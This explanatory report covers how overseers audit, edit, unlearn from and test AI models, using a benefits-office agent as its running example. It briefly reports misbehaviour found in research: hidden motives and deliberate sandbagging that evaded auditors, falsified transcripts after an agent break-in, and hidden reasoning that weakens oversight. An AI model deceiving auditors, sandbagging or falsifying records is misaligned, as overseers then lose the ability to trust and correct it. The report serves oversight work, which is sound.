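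The later NLAs did better than SAEs in a further test, in which an AI auditor investigated a version of the 2025 model. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that auditors without the training data found the hidden motive in less than 3% of attempts without NLAs, and still only 12% to 15% with them. The result also depended on which layer the NLA read. At a later layer, its texts mentioned some of the model's odd habits but not the motive behind them.

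Access to the right training data was more useful than any of these tools. Auditors who could search only the pre-training text, which contained the invented papers, did better than those who could search all the training data. The second group mostly searched the later stages of training, where they expected the problem to be. For the benefits office, the easiest first step may be to ask the firm to search the case notes used in training for employer X.

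Success also varies with the kind of trait. Some models deliberately do badly on tests to hide what they can do. Sheshadri and colleagues report that the auditors in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) could not identify these models from the outside.

### What the tools do in production

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from seeking a complete account of how models work, which has proved difficult, to safety research likely to produce results within 18 months. Translating activations into text has been easier, and Anthropic now uses tools that do this as the basis for monitors in production. The team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

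The research on NLAs suggests why. Besides making false statements, an NLA writes about 500 tokens (words or parts of words) for every activation it reads. This makes it impractical for transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens, so an investigator has to choose which passages to read. In one experiment, the model's suspicion that it was being tested showed up less often in the NLA's output than in the model's own written answers, probably because the researchers had sampled only 50 points in each long response. Probes take little enough computation to run on everything, but they detect only the concepts their developer chose.

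The case for using the tools anyway is that overseers mostly rely on a model's outputs and written reasoning, which are becoming weaker evidence. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Written records can also be false. After OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a security test in July 2026, the evaluator METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it assessed had been successfully falsified in places, according to Henry. A monitor that reads activations can add evidence even if it misses a lot, as long as it doesn't miss the same things as a monitor that reads text.

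### Changing one fact with ROME

If the tools point to a specific wrong belief, an engineer can try knowledge editing. Meng and colleagues (2022) introduced the method that shaped this field, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. ROME treats one weight matrix in a middle layer as a lookup table. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) explains that any matrix can be seen as a memory that turns keys into values. When the model reads "the Eiffel Tower", the activations that enter the matrix are the key, and the output is the value, which helps later layers produce "Paris".

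ROME replaces the matrix $W$ with a new one, $W'$:

$$W' = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k)^{\mathsf T}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v - Wk}{(C^{-1}k)^{\mathsf T}k}$$

- $k$ is the key, the activations entering the matrix at the last token of the subject's name.
- $v$ is the new value. The software finds it by adjusting the matrix's output until the model gives the desired answer.
- $Wk$ is the value the matrix gives now, so $v - Wk$ is the change needed.
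- $C$ records which keys are common in ordinary text. It is the average of each sampled key multiplied by its own transpose, and $C^{-1}$ is its inverse.
- $\mathsf T$ means transpose, which turns a column of numbers into a row.
- $\Lambda$ is the needed change, scaled so that the key $k$ gives exactly $v$.

The added part is a rank-one matrix, a column multiplied by a row. For any other key $q$, the output changes by $\Lambda\,(C^{-1}k)^{\mathsf T}q$. This output stays the same only if $(C^{-1}k)^{\mathsf T}q$ is zero. $C^{-1}$ is there to keep this number small for keys that are common in ordinary text.

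A small example shows the side effect. Let $W$ and $C$ both be the identity matrix, which returns every key unchanged, and let the engineer want $k = (1,0)$ to give $v = (0,1)$. Then $\Lambda = (0,1) - (1,0) = (-1,1)$, and

$$W' = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}-1\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

| Key | Output before | Output after |
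|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the edited one | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| (0.6, 0.8), a related one | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.4) |
| (0, 1), an unrelated one | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

If the edited key is employer X, the related one might be a firm with a similar name in the same trade. The engineer didn't mean to change anything about that firm, but the edit has changed the layer's output for it a lot. A real layer has thousands of dimensions, so most keys overlap much less than these do, but because of superposition, probably few have no overlap at all.

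### What an edit misses and what it breaks

Meng and colleagues built ROME to study where models store knowledge, and they named several of its limits. An edit works in only one direction, so if an engineer changes the model's answer to "Are payslips from employer X reliable?", the model may still name X when asked which employers send forged payslips. They also studied only factual associations, whereas the agent's fault may be a tendency to recommend holds.

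It is also unclear whether locating a fact tells an engineer where to edit. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase and colleagues, 2023) found that the layer where tracing locates a fact is a poor guide to the layer where an edit works best. Some later work skips the search, including *CounterMoral* (2026), a study of editing moral judgements that used ROME at the default layer set by a software package. Its main tests were on GPT2-XL, a model from 2019, and an overseer should be cautious about applying results from such models to current ones.

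Editing a fact in a model's weights often leaves the model's related conclusions unchanged. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested whether models applied an implanted fact to related problems, kept to it when challenged, and represented it internally like things they had learned normally. Editing the weights directly did not implant facts this deeply. At the benefits office, an edited model might call X's payslips reliable and still recommend extra checks for X's staff.

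An edit can also damage the structure that lets a model draw such inferences. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) reports experiments in which small models learned an artificial network of related entities. Editing what a model had learned about one entity distorted its internal representation of others, and both recall and reasoning got worse.

Many edits in a row make the problem worse. Suppose the engineer in the small example notices the damage to the related key and uses a second edit to restore its output to (0.6, 0.8). The matrix becomes

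$$W'' = \begin{pmatrix}0.36&0.48\\0.64&0.52\end{pmatrix}$$

The related key is right again, but the first key now gives (0.36, 0.64) instead of (0, 1), so the repair has partly undone the correction. The unrelated key, which the first edit did not change, now gives (0.48, 0.52). Solving for both edits together would give the right output for both keys, but would move the unrelated one further, to (0.75, 0.25). Later methods solve for many edits together, and some restrict the changes to directions that the model's other knowledge hardly uses. This reduces the interference, but each edit still uses up some of the available directions.

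Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) found in *The Mirage of Model Editing* that single edits worked 38.5% of the time under more realistic conditions, compared with the 96.8% reported in earlier work. The biggest flaw in the earlier tests was that they showed the model the correct answer up to each word it had to produce, and stopped it at the correct length. A model that would have begun with a wrong word, or added a contradiction after the right answer, could therefore still pass. When the researchers applied edits one after another, the editing methods failed badly after only 1,000 edits.

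The overseer should therefore ask to see complete answers from the edited model. The test questions should cover reworded and reversed versions of the corrected fact, its consequences, and unrelated claims that the model handled properly before the edit.

### Editing, more training or an earlier version

Fine-tuning on corrected material is slower than editing but usually changes what the model has learned more thoroughly. Slocum and colleagues had the most success when they trained models on many invented documents that treated the new fact as true. Even then, implanted facts that contradicted basic knowledge about the world remained fragile. Correcting what a model has learned about one employer's payslips should be easier. The firm could generate case notes in which staff judge X's payslips on their merits, and mix in ordinary notes so that the model doesn't lose its ability to handle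 other claims.

Fine-tuning changes many more weights than ROME does, and its effects can spread unexpectedly. Betley and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2026 that models trained on the narrow task of writing insecure code sometimes behaved badly on unrelated subjects. A correction made by fine-tuning therefore needs to be tested at least as broadly as an edit.

Restoring an earlier version is the only one of these corrections with a well-understood result, because the office has already used that version. If the suspicion came from the latest fine-tuning, the firm can restore the previous weights, or detach the add-on weights if it used them. The model also loses everything useful it learned from that year of case notes, and any other faults the fine-tuning had fixed come back. Restoring doesn't help if the fault is older than the oldest saved version.

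The firm would do well to restore the earlier version first, so that the agent stops repeating the mistake, and then remove or correct the misleading case notes and fine-tune again. Editing makes most sense as a temporary fix for one clear factual error when the firm needs to keep using the latest version.

Engineers who kept a record of a single ROME edit can reverse it exactly by subtracting what they added. After several edits, subtraction works less well, because each later edit was calculated for weights that included the earlier ones. Without a record, an auditor may still find traces of an edit. A rank-one update adds multiples of the same row of numbers to every row of the matrix, and *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows how this pattern can help identify the edited layer. The firm should still log its edits, because such traces are a poor substitute for a record.

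### What a deployer can use without the weights

| Tool | Can a deployer use it through an online interface? |
|---|---|
| Probes, SAEs, activation oracles and NLAs | No, unless the company that holds the weights runs them |
| Knowledge editing | No |
| Fine-tuning | Only if that company offers it as a service |
| An earlier version | Only while that company keeps it available |
| Questioning the model in many varied ways | Yes, although some techniques need more than ordinary chat |

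Outside tools did well in *AuditBench*, but the benefits office may not be able to use the best three, because they all depend on features that many online services don't provide. The office would need to write the beginning of the model's answer, have the model write the user's next message, or have it continue plain text outside the chat format. The office can always vary its questions, and another language model can write hundreds of them.

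For closed models, Henry suggests running a smaller open model on the same inputs and reading its activations instead. This might show that a claim contains something models commonly treat as suspicious, but it can't show what the office's own model learned from the case notes, because the smaller model was never given them.

The office can also put a correction in the prompt, such as an instruction to judge payslips from employer X by the same standard as any others. This leaves the weights unchanged, so the software has to include the instruction in every prompt, and staff should check that it changes the recommendations.

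For anything more, the office needs help from the firm, which may in turn need help from the company that supplies the model. The AI Act requires a written agreement between those two, which could name the tests the supplier will run and how long it will keep old versions of the model. The agreement should also require the supplier to share the evidence behind its findings. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood. A supplier's statement that it probed the model and found no bias would mean little without the examples it used, the false alarm rate and the cases the probe missed.

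## Can knowledge be removed from a model's weights?

The only sure way to remove knowledge from a model's weights is to retrain the model without the data it came from. Quicker methods usually make the knowledge harder to reach. In tests published in 2026, a little further training or a less direct question often brought much of it back.

Suppose the software firm fine-tuned the benefits agent's model on a year of case notes, including the note that wrongly called Mr Brandt's payslip a forgery. The office has since erased the note from the agent's memory, along with everything the agent derived from it. Mr Brandt now asks whether the model's weights still contain information from the note.

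### Exact, certified and approximate unlearning

The training data is $D$, and the part to remove, called the forget set, is $F$. For Mr Brandt, $F$ is one note. The standard for success is a model trained on everything in $D$ except $F$. Training involves chance, such as the random order of the examples, so two runs on the same data give different weights. The definitions therefore compare probabilities.

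*Exact unlearning* means that for every set $S$ of possible weights,

$$\Pr[\theta_u \in S] = \Pr[\theta_r \in S]$$

where $\theta_u$ are the weights after unlearning and $\theta_r$ are the weights after retraining without $F$. Retraining meets this standard automatically. Xu and colleagues point out that giving the same answers to a finite list of questions does not.

*Certified unlearning* allows a small difference but requires a proof that it stays within a stated bound:

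$$\Pr[\theta_u \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[\theta_r \in S] + \delta$$

The same must hold with $\theta_u$ and $\theta_r$ swapped. If $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.00001$, and retraining has a 10% chance of producing a model that calls Mr Brandt's payslip forged, then certified unlearning has at most about an 11.1% chance of producing one.

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, count this bound as one form of approximate unlearning, since the match isn't perfect. But the term usually refers to methods with no proven bound, and nearly all research on large language models uses these methods. The only evidence that they work is their test results, which depend on which questions the testers thought to ask.

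Neither guarantee is practical for the largest models. *Unlearning in LLMs* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026) describes even partial retraining as requiring too much computation for models with billions or trillions of weights. Certified methods need less computation, but their proofs depend on mathematical conditions that large neural networks don't meet. For example, Guo and colleagues proved such a guarantee in 2020 for linear classifiers, which are far simpler.

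Mr Brandt's case is easier because his note entered only during fine-tuning. Restoring the version from before that stage and fine-tuning it again without the note counts as exact unlearning and requires one fine-tuning run. The firm must also remove anything the agent wrote based on the note. If last year's training data included the agent's weekly summaries, the suspicion could get back into the weights through them.

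### Training on separate shards

Some developers may want to prepare for removal before they train. In 2021, Bourtoule and colleagues proposed SISA, which stands for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated:

1. Split the training data at random into shards.
2. Train a separate model on each shard.
3. Combine the models' answers, for example by a vote.
4. When someone asks for a record's removal, retrain only the model whose shard contained it.

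Within a shard, the developer adds the data in slices and saves the model after each one. The developer can then retrain from the last version saved before the unwanted record was added.

With 20 shards, one deletion affects 5% of the data. Ten random deletions affect fewer than ten shards on average, because some land in the same one. Each deletion misses a given shard with probability 0.95, so the expected share of shards to retrain is

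$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$$

or about eight of the 20. After 45 deletions the figure is 90%, and sharding saves very little. Handling requests in batches helps somewhat, since ten separate retrainings would cost 50% of a full run instead of 40%. So does putting all of one claimant's notes in the same shard, if people tend to ask for all their notes to go at once.

SISA sped up removal considerably for image classifiers and models of tabular data. Lizzo and Heck consider it rarely practical for modern language models because it needs a special training process and much more storage. Each model is also trained on only a twentieth of the data, and language models need a lot of text. The data must be sharded before training, so SISA can't be applied to a model that already exists.

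### Three approximate methods

Most approximate methods continue training the model with a new objective. The objective usually includes a second term that rewards the model for keeping its performance on other data.

*Gradient ascent* reverses ordinary training and makes the unwanted texts less probable by minimising

$$\mathcal L_{\text{GA}} = \mathbb E_{x\in F}[\log \pi(x)]$$

where $\pi(x)$ is the probability the model gives to text $x$. This loss has no lower limit, so the method keeps pushing long after the model has stopped producing the text. The changes spread to weights that other abilities need, and Lizzo and Heck call the method notoriously unstable at scale.

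*Negative preference optimisation* (NPO) treats the unwanted text as a bad answer that the model should come to prefer less. It compares the current probability with the probability before unlearning, $\pi_0(x)$:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb E_{x\in F}\left[\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right)\right], \qquad r = \frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}$$

Differentiating this with respect to $\log \pi(x)$ gives the strength of the push, $2r^{\beta}/(1+r^{\beta})$. With $\beta = 1$, the strength starts at 1 and falls to 0.18 when the text is ten times less likely than before, and to 0.02 when it is a hundred times less likely. Under gradient ascent it would stay at 1. NPO therefore still damages the model, but more slowly than gradient ascent does.

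*Representation misdirection for unlearning* (RMU) scrambles the model's internal activations. For every token $t$ of an unwanted text, it pushes the activations $h(t)$ at a chosen layer towards a random direction $u$, scaled by a constant $c$:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{RMU}} = \mathbb E_{x\in F}\Big[\sum_{t\in x} \lVert h(t) - c\,u\rVert^2\Big]$$

Later layers then receive noise where they used to receive information about the topic. The model becomes unreliable on the subject rather than behaving like a model that never learned it. RMU can also damage the model's knowledge of neighbouring subjects. Xiao, Xu and colleagues tested it on Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026). The model's score on a broad knowledge exam fell from 65.1% to 52.8% when the target was cybersecurity, and to 45.5% when it was biology.

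### What the benchmarks compare

Only some of the common benchmarks compare the unlearned model with a retrained one. TOFU makes this comparison using 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. Because the authors are invented, researchers can be sure that the model learned about them only in fine-tuning, and retraining without a few of them takes little compute. MUSE, which uses books and news articles, also includes a retrained model, but only some of its measures use it. RWKU, which covers real famous people, and WMDP have no retrained model. In WMDP, success is a low score on multiple-choice questions related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons.

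TOFU's main measure, forget quality, is the p-value from a statistical test of whether the unlearned and retrained models differ in how strongly they favour correct answers over wrong ones. A value near 1 means the test found no sign of a difference, and a value near 0 means the models clearly differ.

*TULIP* (Kim, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found that NPO's forget quality on Llama-3.1-8B fell from 0.81 when it removed 1% of the authors to 0.24 at 5% and 0.00 at 10%. Some of this drop may come from the test itself, because it compares 40 questions at 1% and 400 at 10%, and a larger sample can reveal a smaller difference. But Kim and colleagues' own method scored 0.72 at 10%, so sample size alone doesn't explain NPO's failure there.

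Damage to other abilities also grew with the size of the request. On a smaller Llama model with 3 billion weights, the score for general usefulness with NPO fell from 0.86 for a 1% request to 0.69 for a 10% request. With gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on the other data, it fell from 0.85 to 0.48.

Kim and colleagues also ran an experiment that helps explain why changing a model's outputs may leave its knowledge in place. They took a model that had not been trained on the forget set and replaced its activations at one layer, for one token, with those of a model that had. Before the replacement, the first model predicted 61% of the answer tokens correctly, probably because many were ordinary words. Afterwards, it predicted all of them correctly. The model trained on the forget set had therefore computed the answer by a middle layer, and its later layers only had to turn it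 into words. A method that mostly disturbs those later layers can stop the model from giving an answer that it still computes internally.

The layer at which this happened varied widely between inputs. RMU and similar methods intervene at the same layer for every text, whereas TULIP estimates the layer for each input, which seems to be why it did better.

### Knowledge that returns after further training

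Xiao and colleagues used a test that distinguishes recovering old knowledge from learning it again. They split the unwanted facts into two groups that shared as little information as possible and had the model unlearn both. They then retrained it on the first group and asked about the second. Since the retraining data didn't contain the answers, any that came back must have survived the unlearning.

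The table shows Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions. Each has four possible answers, so guessing would give about 25%.

| Method | After unlearning | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6% | – |
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% |
| MLP Breaking, another way of scrambling activations | 27.3% | 55.8% |
| MLP Breaking, with widely shared directions removed from each weight update | 20.2% | 37.2% |
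| The same, aimed at minor components | 25.9% | 31.6% |

After RMU, the model regained about 90% of the accuracy it had lost. Xiao and colleagues explain this by splitting the variation in the model's activations into components. A few dominant components account for most of the variation and are common to many texts, while the many minor ones seem to carry more of what is specific to one text. Standard unlearning mostly changes the dominant components, and further training on similar material changes them back because that material involves them too.

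Under simplifying assumptions, they estimate the share of a change that further training reverses as

$$1 - e^{-c\,\sigma^2 T}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variation along the component, $T$ is the number of training steps and $c$ is a constant. Suppose one component varies 100 times as much as another. By the time training has reversed 95% of the change in the first, it has reversed only about 3% of the change in the second. Their method therefore removes the dominant components before calculating the unlearning loss, so that the change goes mainly into the minor ones.

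The last row of the table is encouraging, though most of the improvement came from the earlier technique in the row above it. Focusing on minor components reduced the recovered score only from 54.6% to 53.9% when added to RMU alone. The rebound in the fourth row also looks worse than it is, because the model started below chance and would have gained almost five points just by guessing. The method also reduced recovery on two other models of similar size, but nobody knows yet whether it would work on much larger ones.

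Further training can bring back removed knowledge even when the new data is unrelated to it. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, tested this on TOFU with Llama-2-7B, an older open model. They had the model unlearn ten invented authors, including their full names, and then fine-tuned it on one of two sets of questions. The first set was about the same authors but didn't ask for their names. The second asked for the full names of different authors, in almost the same words as the questions the model had unlearned.

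With all three unlearning methods, training on similarly worded questions about other people brought back more of the names than training on different questions about the same authors. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, the questions about the same authors recovered no names, while the similarly worded ones restored names within a few updates. Unlearning had mainly suppressed the standard phrasing ("The full name of the author is ...") and had done less to the names themselves, so the names came back once training restored the phrasing. Some of the effect may also come from practice at the same task, because only the similarly worded questions asked for names.

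This is worrying for the benefits office, whose case notes probably follow a standard form. If the firm unlearns Mr Brandt's note in June and fine-tunes the model on new notes about other claimants in July, those notes will have the same structure as his.

The researchers found a fairly simple remedy, which was to have GPT-4o reword the questions in many ways before the model unlearned them. After 50 unlearning steps, training on the similarly worded data no longer restored the names. The model also needed fewer steps to forget the names, so it kept more of its knowledge of the remaining authors.

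### Leaks through reasoning and rounding

A model that no longer states a fact when asked directly may still use it in its reasoning. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six unlearning methods on three open models with direct questions and six kinds of indirect question. For example, a model that has supposedly forgotten a man's country of citizenship might still correctly name the continent that country is in.

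The table gives some of their results for Llama-3.1-8B. Each figure is the fall in accuracy as a share of the model's original accuracy, so 100% would mean the model got every question wrong after unlearning.

| Kind of question | Gradient ascent | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 72.0% | 71.9% | 22.0% |
| Following a chain of facts | 82.8% | 60.6% | 33.0% |
| Ruling out the alternatives | 33.3% | 31.4% | 81.3% |
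| Reasoning back from a false consequence | 88.6% | 26.8% | 10.6% |

NPO looks fairly successful on direct questions but much less so on the last two kinds. The weak points differ between methods, so a tester can't rely on one hard kind of question. Another method made the model better at some indirect questions than it was before unlearning. Guessing can't explain all of these differences, although indirect questions may be easier to guess because there are fewer continents than countries.

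Qian and colleagues also tried three ways of recovering facts that the models seemed to have forgotten. One was rounding the weights to fewer digits, which companies often do to make a model cheaper to run. On Llama-3.1-8B, this restored 85.7% of the directly tested answers suppressed by gradient ascent and 82.3% of those suppressed by NPO. This is probably because unlearning changes each weight only slightly. If it moves a weight from 0.43 to 0.44, for example, both values round to 0.4 at one decimal place.

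No method did well at forgetting, resisting recovery and preserving the model's reasoning at the same time. The method that resisted recovery best on Llama-3.1-8B halved the model's score on a set of reasoning tasks. RMU preserved 99.2% of the original score, but much of the knowledge could still be recovered.

### Does suppression count as unlearning?

In a position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Yoon, Jun and No argue that researchers overuse the word "unlearning". They would keep it for removing the influence of a precisely specified set of training data, judged against a model retrained without that data. They would use terms like suppression, editing or alignment for other aims, such as refusing dangerous requests or not talking about a certain person.

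They argue in part that these other aims depend on policy choices that no one can settle by examining the training data. A request to "forget Stephen King" might cover the facts of his life, his novels, quotations from them or the films based on them. Someone has to decide which, and two developers could reasonably decide differently.

They also argue that using the word "unlearning" loosely leads to misleading tests. Many studies treat a lower score on questions about the forget set as better. But a retrained model would still get some of those questions partly right from its other knowledge, so a model that refuses them all gets the best result while behaving less like the retrained one. The model that refuses may also have kept abilities it gained from the forget set. Suppose a developer trains a model on another company's mathematical reasoning without permission and later has to make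 the model unlearn it. The model might refuse every problem in that data and still be better at mathematics because of it. If a retrained model would lack that skill, true unlearning has to remove it.

Xu and colleagues make the best reply to the strict definition. They note that a request to remove a fact from a language model need not identify any training data, since the fact may come from records that nobody can list. And where retraining is too expensive, nobody can directly check whether a model meets the definition. Yoon, Jun and No answer that researchers can still compare the model with a stated substitute, such as the last version saved before the data came in, or say openly that they are only suppressing an output. They would also accept "unlearning" as a general term with qualifiers, such as "data unlearning" and "behaviour unlearning", if each came with the right kind of evidence,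 so the remaining disagreement is fairly small.

Mr Brandt's case shows why the qualifiers are useful. A model retrained without the mistaken note could still learn the suspicion from the letter inviting him to a fraud interview, if that letter is also among the case notes. The data unlearning would still have been perfect. Suppressing the suspicion might protect him better, even though it removes nothing. An overseer should ask whether a supplier means data unlearning or suppression, and should assume suppression if the supplier's report doesn't mention a comparison model.

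### Keeping knowledge out of the weights

Removing knowledge is hard enough that some developers try to prevent the model from learning it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. The software first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list. The stricter version removed all of these, about 8% of the main training data. In the other version, a small language model checked the flagged documents in the last stage of training and put back those it classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

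The models trained on filtered data resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of text on the forbidden subject. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after training, typically fail within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on unrelated text didn't bring out the knowledge either, presumably because the models had never learned it.

One of filtering's two main weaknesses is that the models could still use dangerous information when it was in the prompt. Likewise, an agent whose weights contain nothing about employer X will act on a lesson about X in its external memory, so the office has to clean up both the weights and the memory.

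The other weakness of filtering is inaccurate labelling. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites a classifier from *Deep Ignorance* that caught 98% of the hazardous biology documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. A filter that flagged fewer documents would keep more of the harmless ones but miss more of the hazardous ones, and a model can learn from those.

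Shilov and colleagues instead let the model learn the unwanted subject in a part of the network that they can delete. They set aside some neurons and other components for it and trained the model under three rules:

- Text labelled as belonging to the subject changes only the set-aside part.
- Text labelled as safe passes through the model with that part switched off.
- Text without a clear label trains the whole model.

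At the end, the researchers set all the weights in the set-aside part to zero. Labelling mistakes do less harm than they do with filtering, because unlabelled text on the subject tends to change the part that already specialises in it. They confirmed this in a small model by measuring which weights such text changed most.

They applied the method to biology in a model with 254 million weights, trained on English Wikipedia. Restoring the model's normal performance on biology then took 92 million tokens of further training, compared with 13 million after RMU and 85 to 92 million after filtering. The method needed about 6% more computation to reach the same general ability.

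*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to several subjects. Its method, GRAM, adds a small module for each subject, which the developer can switch on or off separately. One model can then serve a virologist with the virology module on and everybody else with it off. With four subjects, GRAM performed nearly as well as five separately filtered models but took only as much training as one.

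The researchers measured a model's knowledge of a subject by how far through training an ordinary model would have to get to do equally well. On this scale, 1 is full knowledge, and even a model that has never seen the subject scores well above 0 because it knows the language. When they labelled only half the data, the score on the subjects the model was supposed to lack was 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with filtering.

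Filtering and GRAM both worked better in larger models, up to 5 billion weights, the largest size Roland and colleagues tested. They had only one training run at each of the two largest sizes, and the largest GRAM model gave an odd result on the subject it was meant to keep. They don't know whether the separation survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. They also warn that clean separation may be impossible when a dangerous subject overlaps heavily with a useful one.

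Both approaches require the developer to name the subjects in advance. That is feasible for virology but not for a payslip that turns out to be genuine a year later. The firm could still apply the same principle by training a separate set of add-on weights on each month's case notes. If it later found a mistake in March's notes, it could detach that month's weights and retrain them. Combining many add-ons might hurt performance, though. In Roland and colleagues' tests, ordinary add-on weights (LoRA adapters) worked less well when several were active together, while GRAM's modules did not have this problem.

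### What an overseer can certify

An overseer may have to sign a statement that a model no longer contains something. How much the overseer can truthfully claim depends on what the firm did to remove it.

| What the firm did | What the overseer can certify |
|---|---|
| Retrained without the records, or went back to a version from before them | The firm did not train this version on the listed records |
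| Used a method with a proven bound | This version is within the stated bound of a retrained one, provided the proof's conditions hold |
| Ran an approximate method | This version did not reveal the information in the listed tests |
| Filtered the data before training | The firm removed what its filter flagged, and the filter missed a stated share of a checked sample |
| Switched off a module | The module is off, and the listed tests did not find the knowledge in the rest of the model |

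The first statement depends on the firm having a list of what went into each training run, including any text written by the agent or by an earlier version of the model.

The third is weaker than it sounds, even with many tests. If none of 300 questions reveals the information, the overseer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of questions *of that kind* would. This gives no assurance about other kinds of questions, and the results on indirect questions suggest that these can differ a lot. The tests should therefore include reworded and indirect questions, and should be repeated after some ordinary further training. Xu and colleagues add that testers should set the pass mark before they see any results, and that a claim is unsupported if a test is missing.

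Where possible, the firm should ask the same questions of a model that was never trained on the data, to control for lucky guesses. If the data was added during fine-tuning, the version from before fine-tuning can serve as a rough comparison.

Any certificate issued for an approximate removal method should name the exact version of the model that was tested. If the firm later rounds the weights or fine-tunes the model again, someone has to repeat the tests, because both steps have brought back supposedly removed knowledge.

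An approximate method doesn't justify claiming that the knowledge is gone. It may still be good enough for some purposes, such as making a model less likely to repeat a name while the firm prepares to retrain it properly. But it may not satisfy a GDPR erasure request if someone could still extract the data.

Once the firm has fine-tuned the model again without the note or anything the agent wrote from it, the office can truthfully tell Mr Brandt that the note was not used to train its current model. It still can't assure him that the model doesn't treat him with suspicion.

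## Can overseers tell whether stored material still shapes behaviour?

Overseers can measure how much a note in external memory affects an agent by running the same cases with and without it. The result is reliable only if they run enough cases and remove any other notes with the same information. Material in a model's weights is much harder to test, because exactly removing the effect of one training example requires retraining the model.

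When the supervisor at the benefits office asks whether the lesson about employer X "matters", the question could mean any of these:

- Did the software retrieve the lesson and put it in the prompt for this claim?
- Did the lesson change the recommendation on this claim?
- Has the agent's treatment of X's staff changed over time, whatever the cause?

### What a retrieval log can show

A retrieval log lists what was in the prompt, but as *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) points out, a record's presence there does not establish that the agent used it. In *Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents*, Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues (2026) want every memory to be traceable to its origin so that people can explain and audit its influence. Tracing a memory shows the supervisor where the lesson came from, but it does not establish that the agent used it either.

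Most retrieved memories may have no effect. In *MemCredit*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied an agent doing household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation. They ran the agent twice from the same situation, once with a particular memory in the prompt and once without it. The memory made no measurable difference in 86.9% of 1,041 comparisons. How closely a memory matched the current situation was almost unrelated to how much it helped (correlation −0.011). The model always gave its most likely answer, so the tests could have missed effects too weak to change that answer.

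A supervisor might hope to learn more by comparing outcomes across thousands of logged claims. Behnam (2026), in *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined*, proves that this fails for the commonest design, in which the software retrieves the same number of memories every time. Suppose it always retrieves two, and the agent succeeds in 70% of cases. All of these explanations fit the log equally well:

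| Success with no memories | Effect of each memory | Success with two memories |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | +10 points | 70% |
| 60% | +5 points | 70% |
| 80% | −5 points | 70% |

More cases don't help, because the log has no examples of the agent working with one memory or three. In this simple setting, overseers may be able to tell from the log that one memory is worth more than another, but not whether either does any good. If two memories always appear together, as the lesson and the profile of employer X might, even that comparison is impossible. Behnam checked 55 configurations of 14 standard memory benchmarks and found none in which the log was enough to determine the value of a single memory.

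Varying the number of retrieved memories, and sometimes including relevant ones that the software rarely picks, makes the log more informative. On one set of questions, this raised the share of memories with a measurable value from 0.1% to 79.7% but lowered accuracy by 2.6 points. On another set, accuracy rose by 2.7 points. A benefits office that did this on live claims would be experimenting on claimants, so it should replay old claims instead.

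### Measuring the influence of one item

To put a number on an item's influence, the office can compare the probability of an outcome with and without it, keeping everything else the same. For the lesson about employer X, the influence is

$$I = P(\text{approve}\mid\text{lesson removed}) - P(\text{approve}\mid\text{lesson present})$$

Suppose the office restores the agent's memory as it was in May and replays the woman's housing claim 400 times with the lesson and 400 times without it. The agent recommends approval in 62% of the replays with the lesson and 70% of those without, so the measured influence is 8 points. The standard error of that gap is

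$$\sqrt{\frac{0.62\times 0.38}{400}+\frac{0.70\times 0.30}{400}}\approx 0.033$$

and the 95% interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors either way, runs from about 1.5 to 14.5 points. The lesson very probably counts against her, but the office can't say whether it counts a little or a lot. The uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of replays. A gap of 2 points is a quarter of the size, so detecting it as clearly takes sixteen times as many replays, about 6,400 each.

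The same arithmetic limits what the office can say after it deletes something. If 400 replays each way show no gap, the true gap could still be about 6 points in either direction. It would be more honest for the office to report that range than to say the influence is gone.

The replays also do not prove that the lesson caused the hold in May. The agent holds this claim in 38% of replays with the lesson and 30% without it. If the lesson never prevents a hold, it causes 8 of every 38 holds, so the chance that it caused the one in May is about 21%.

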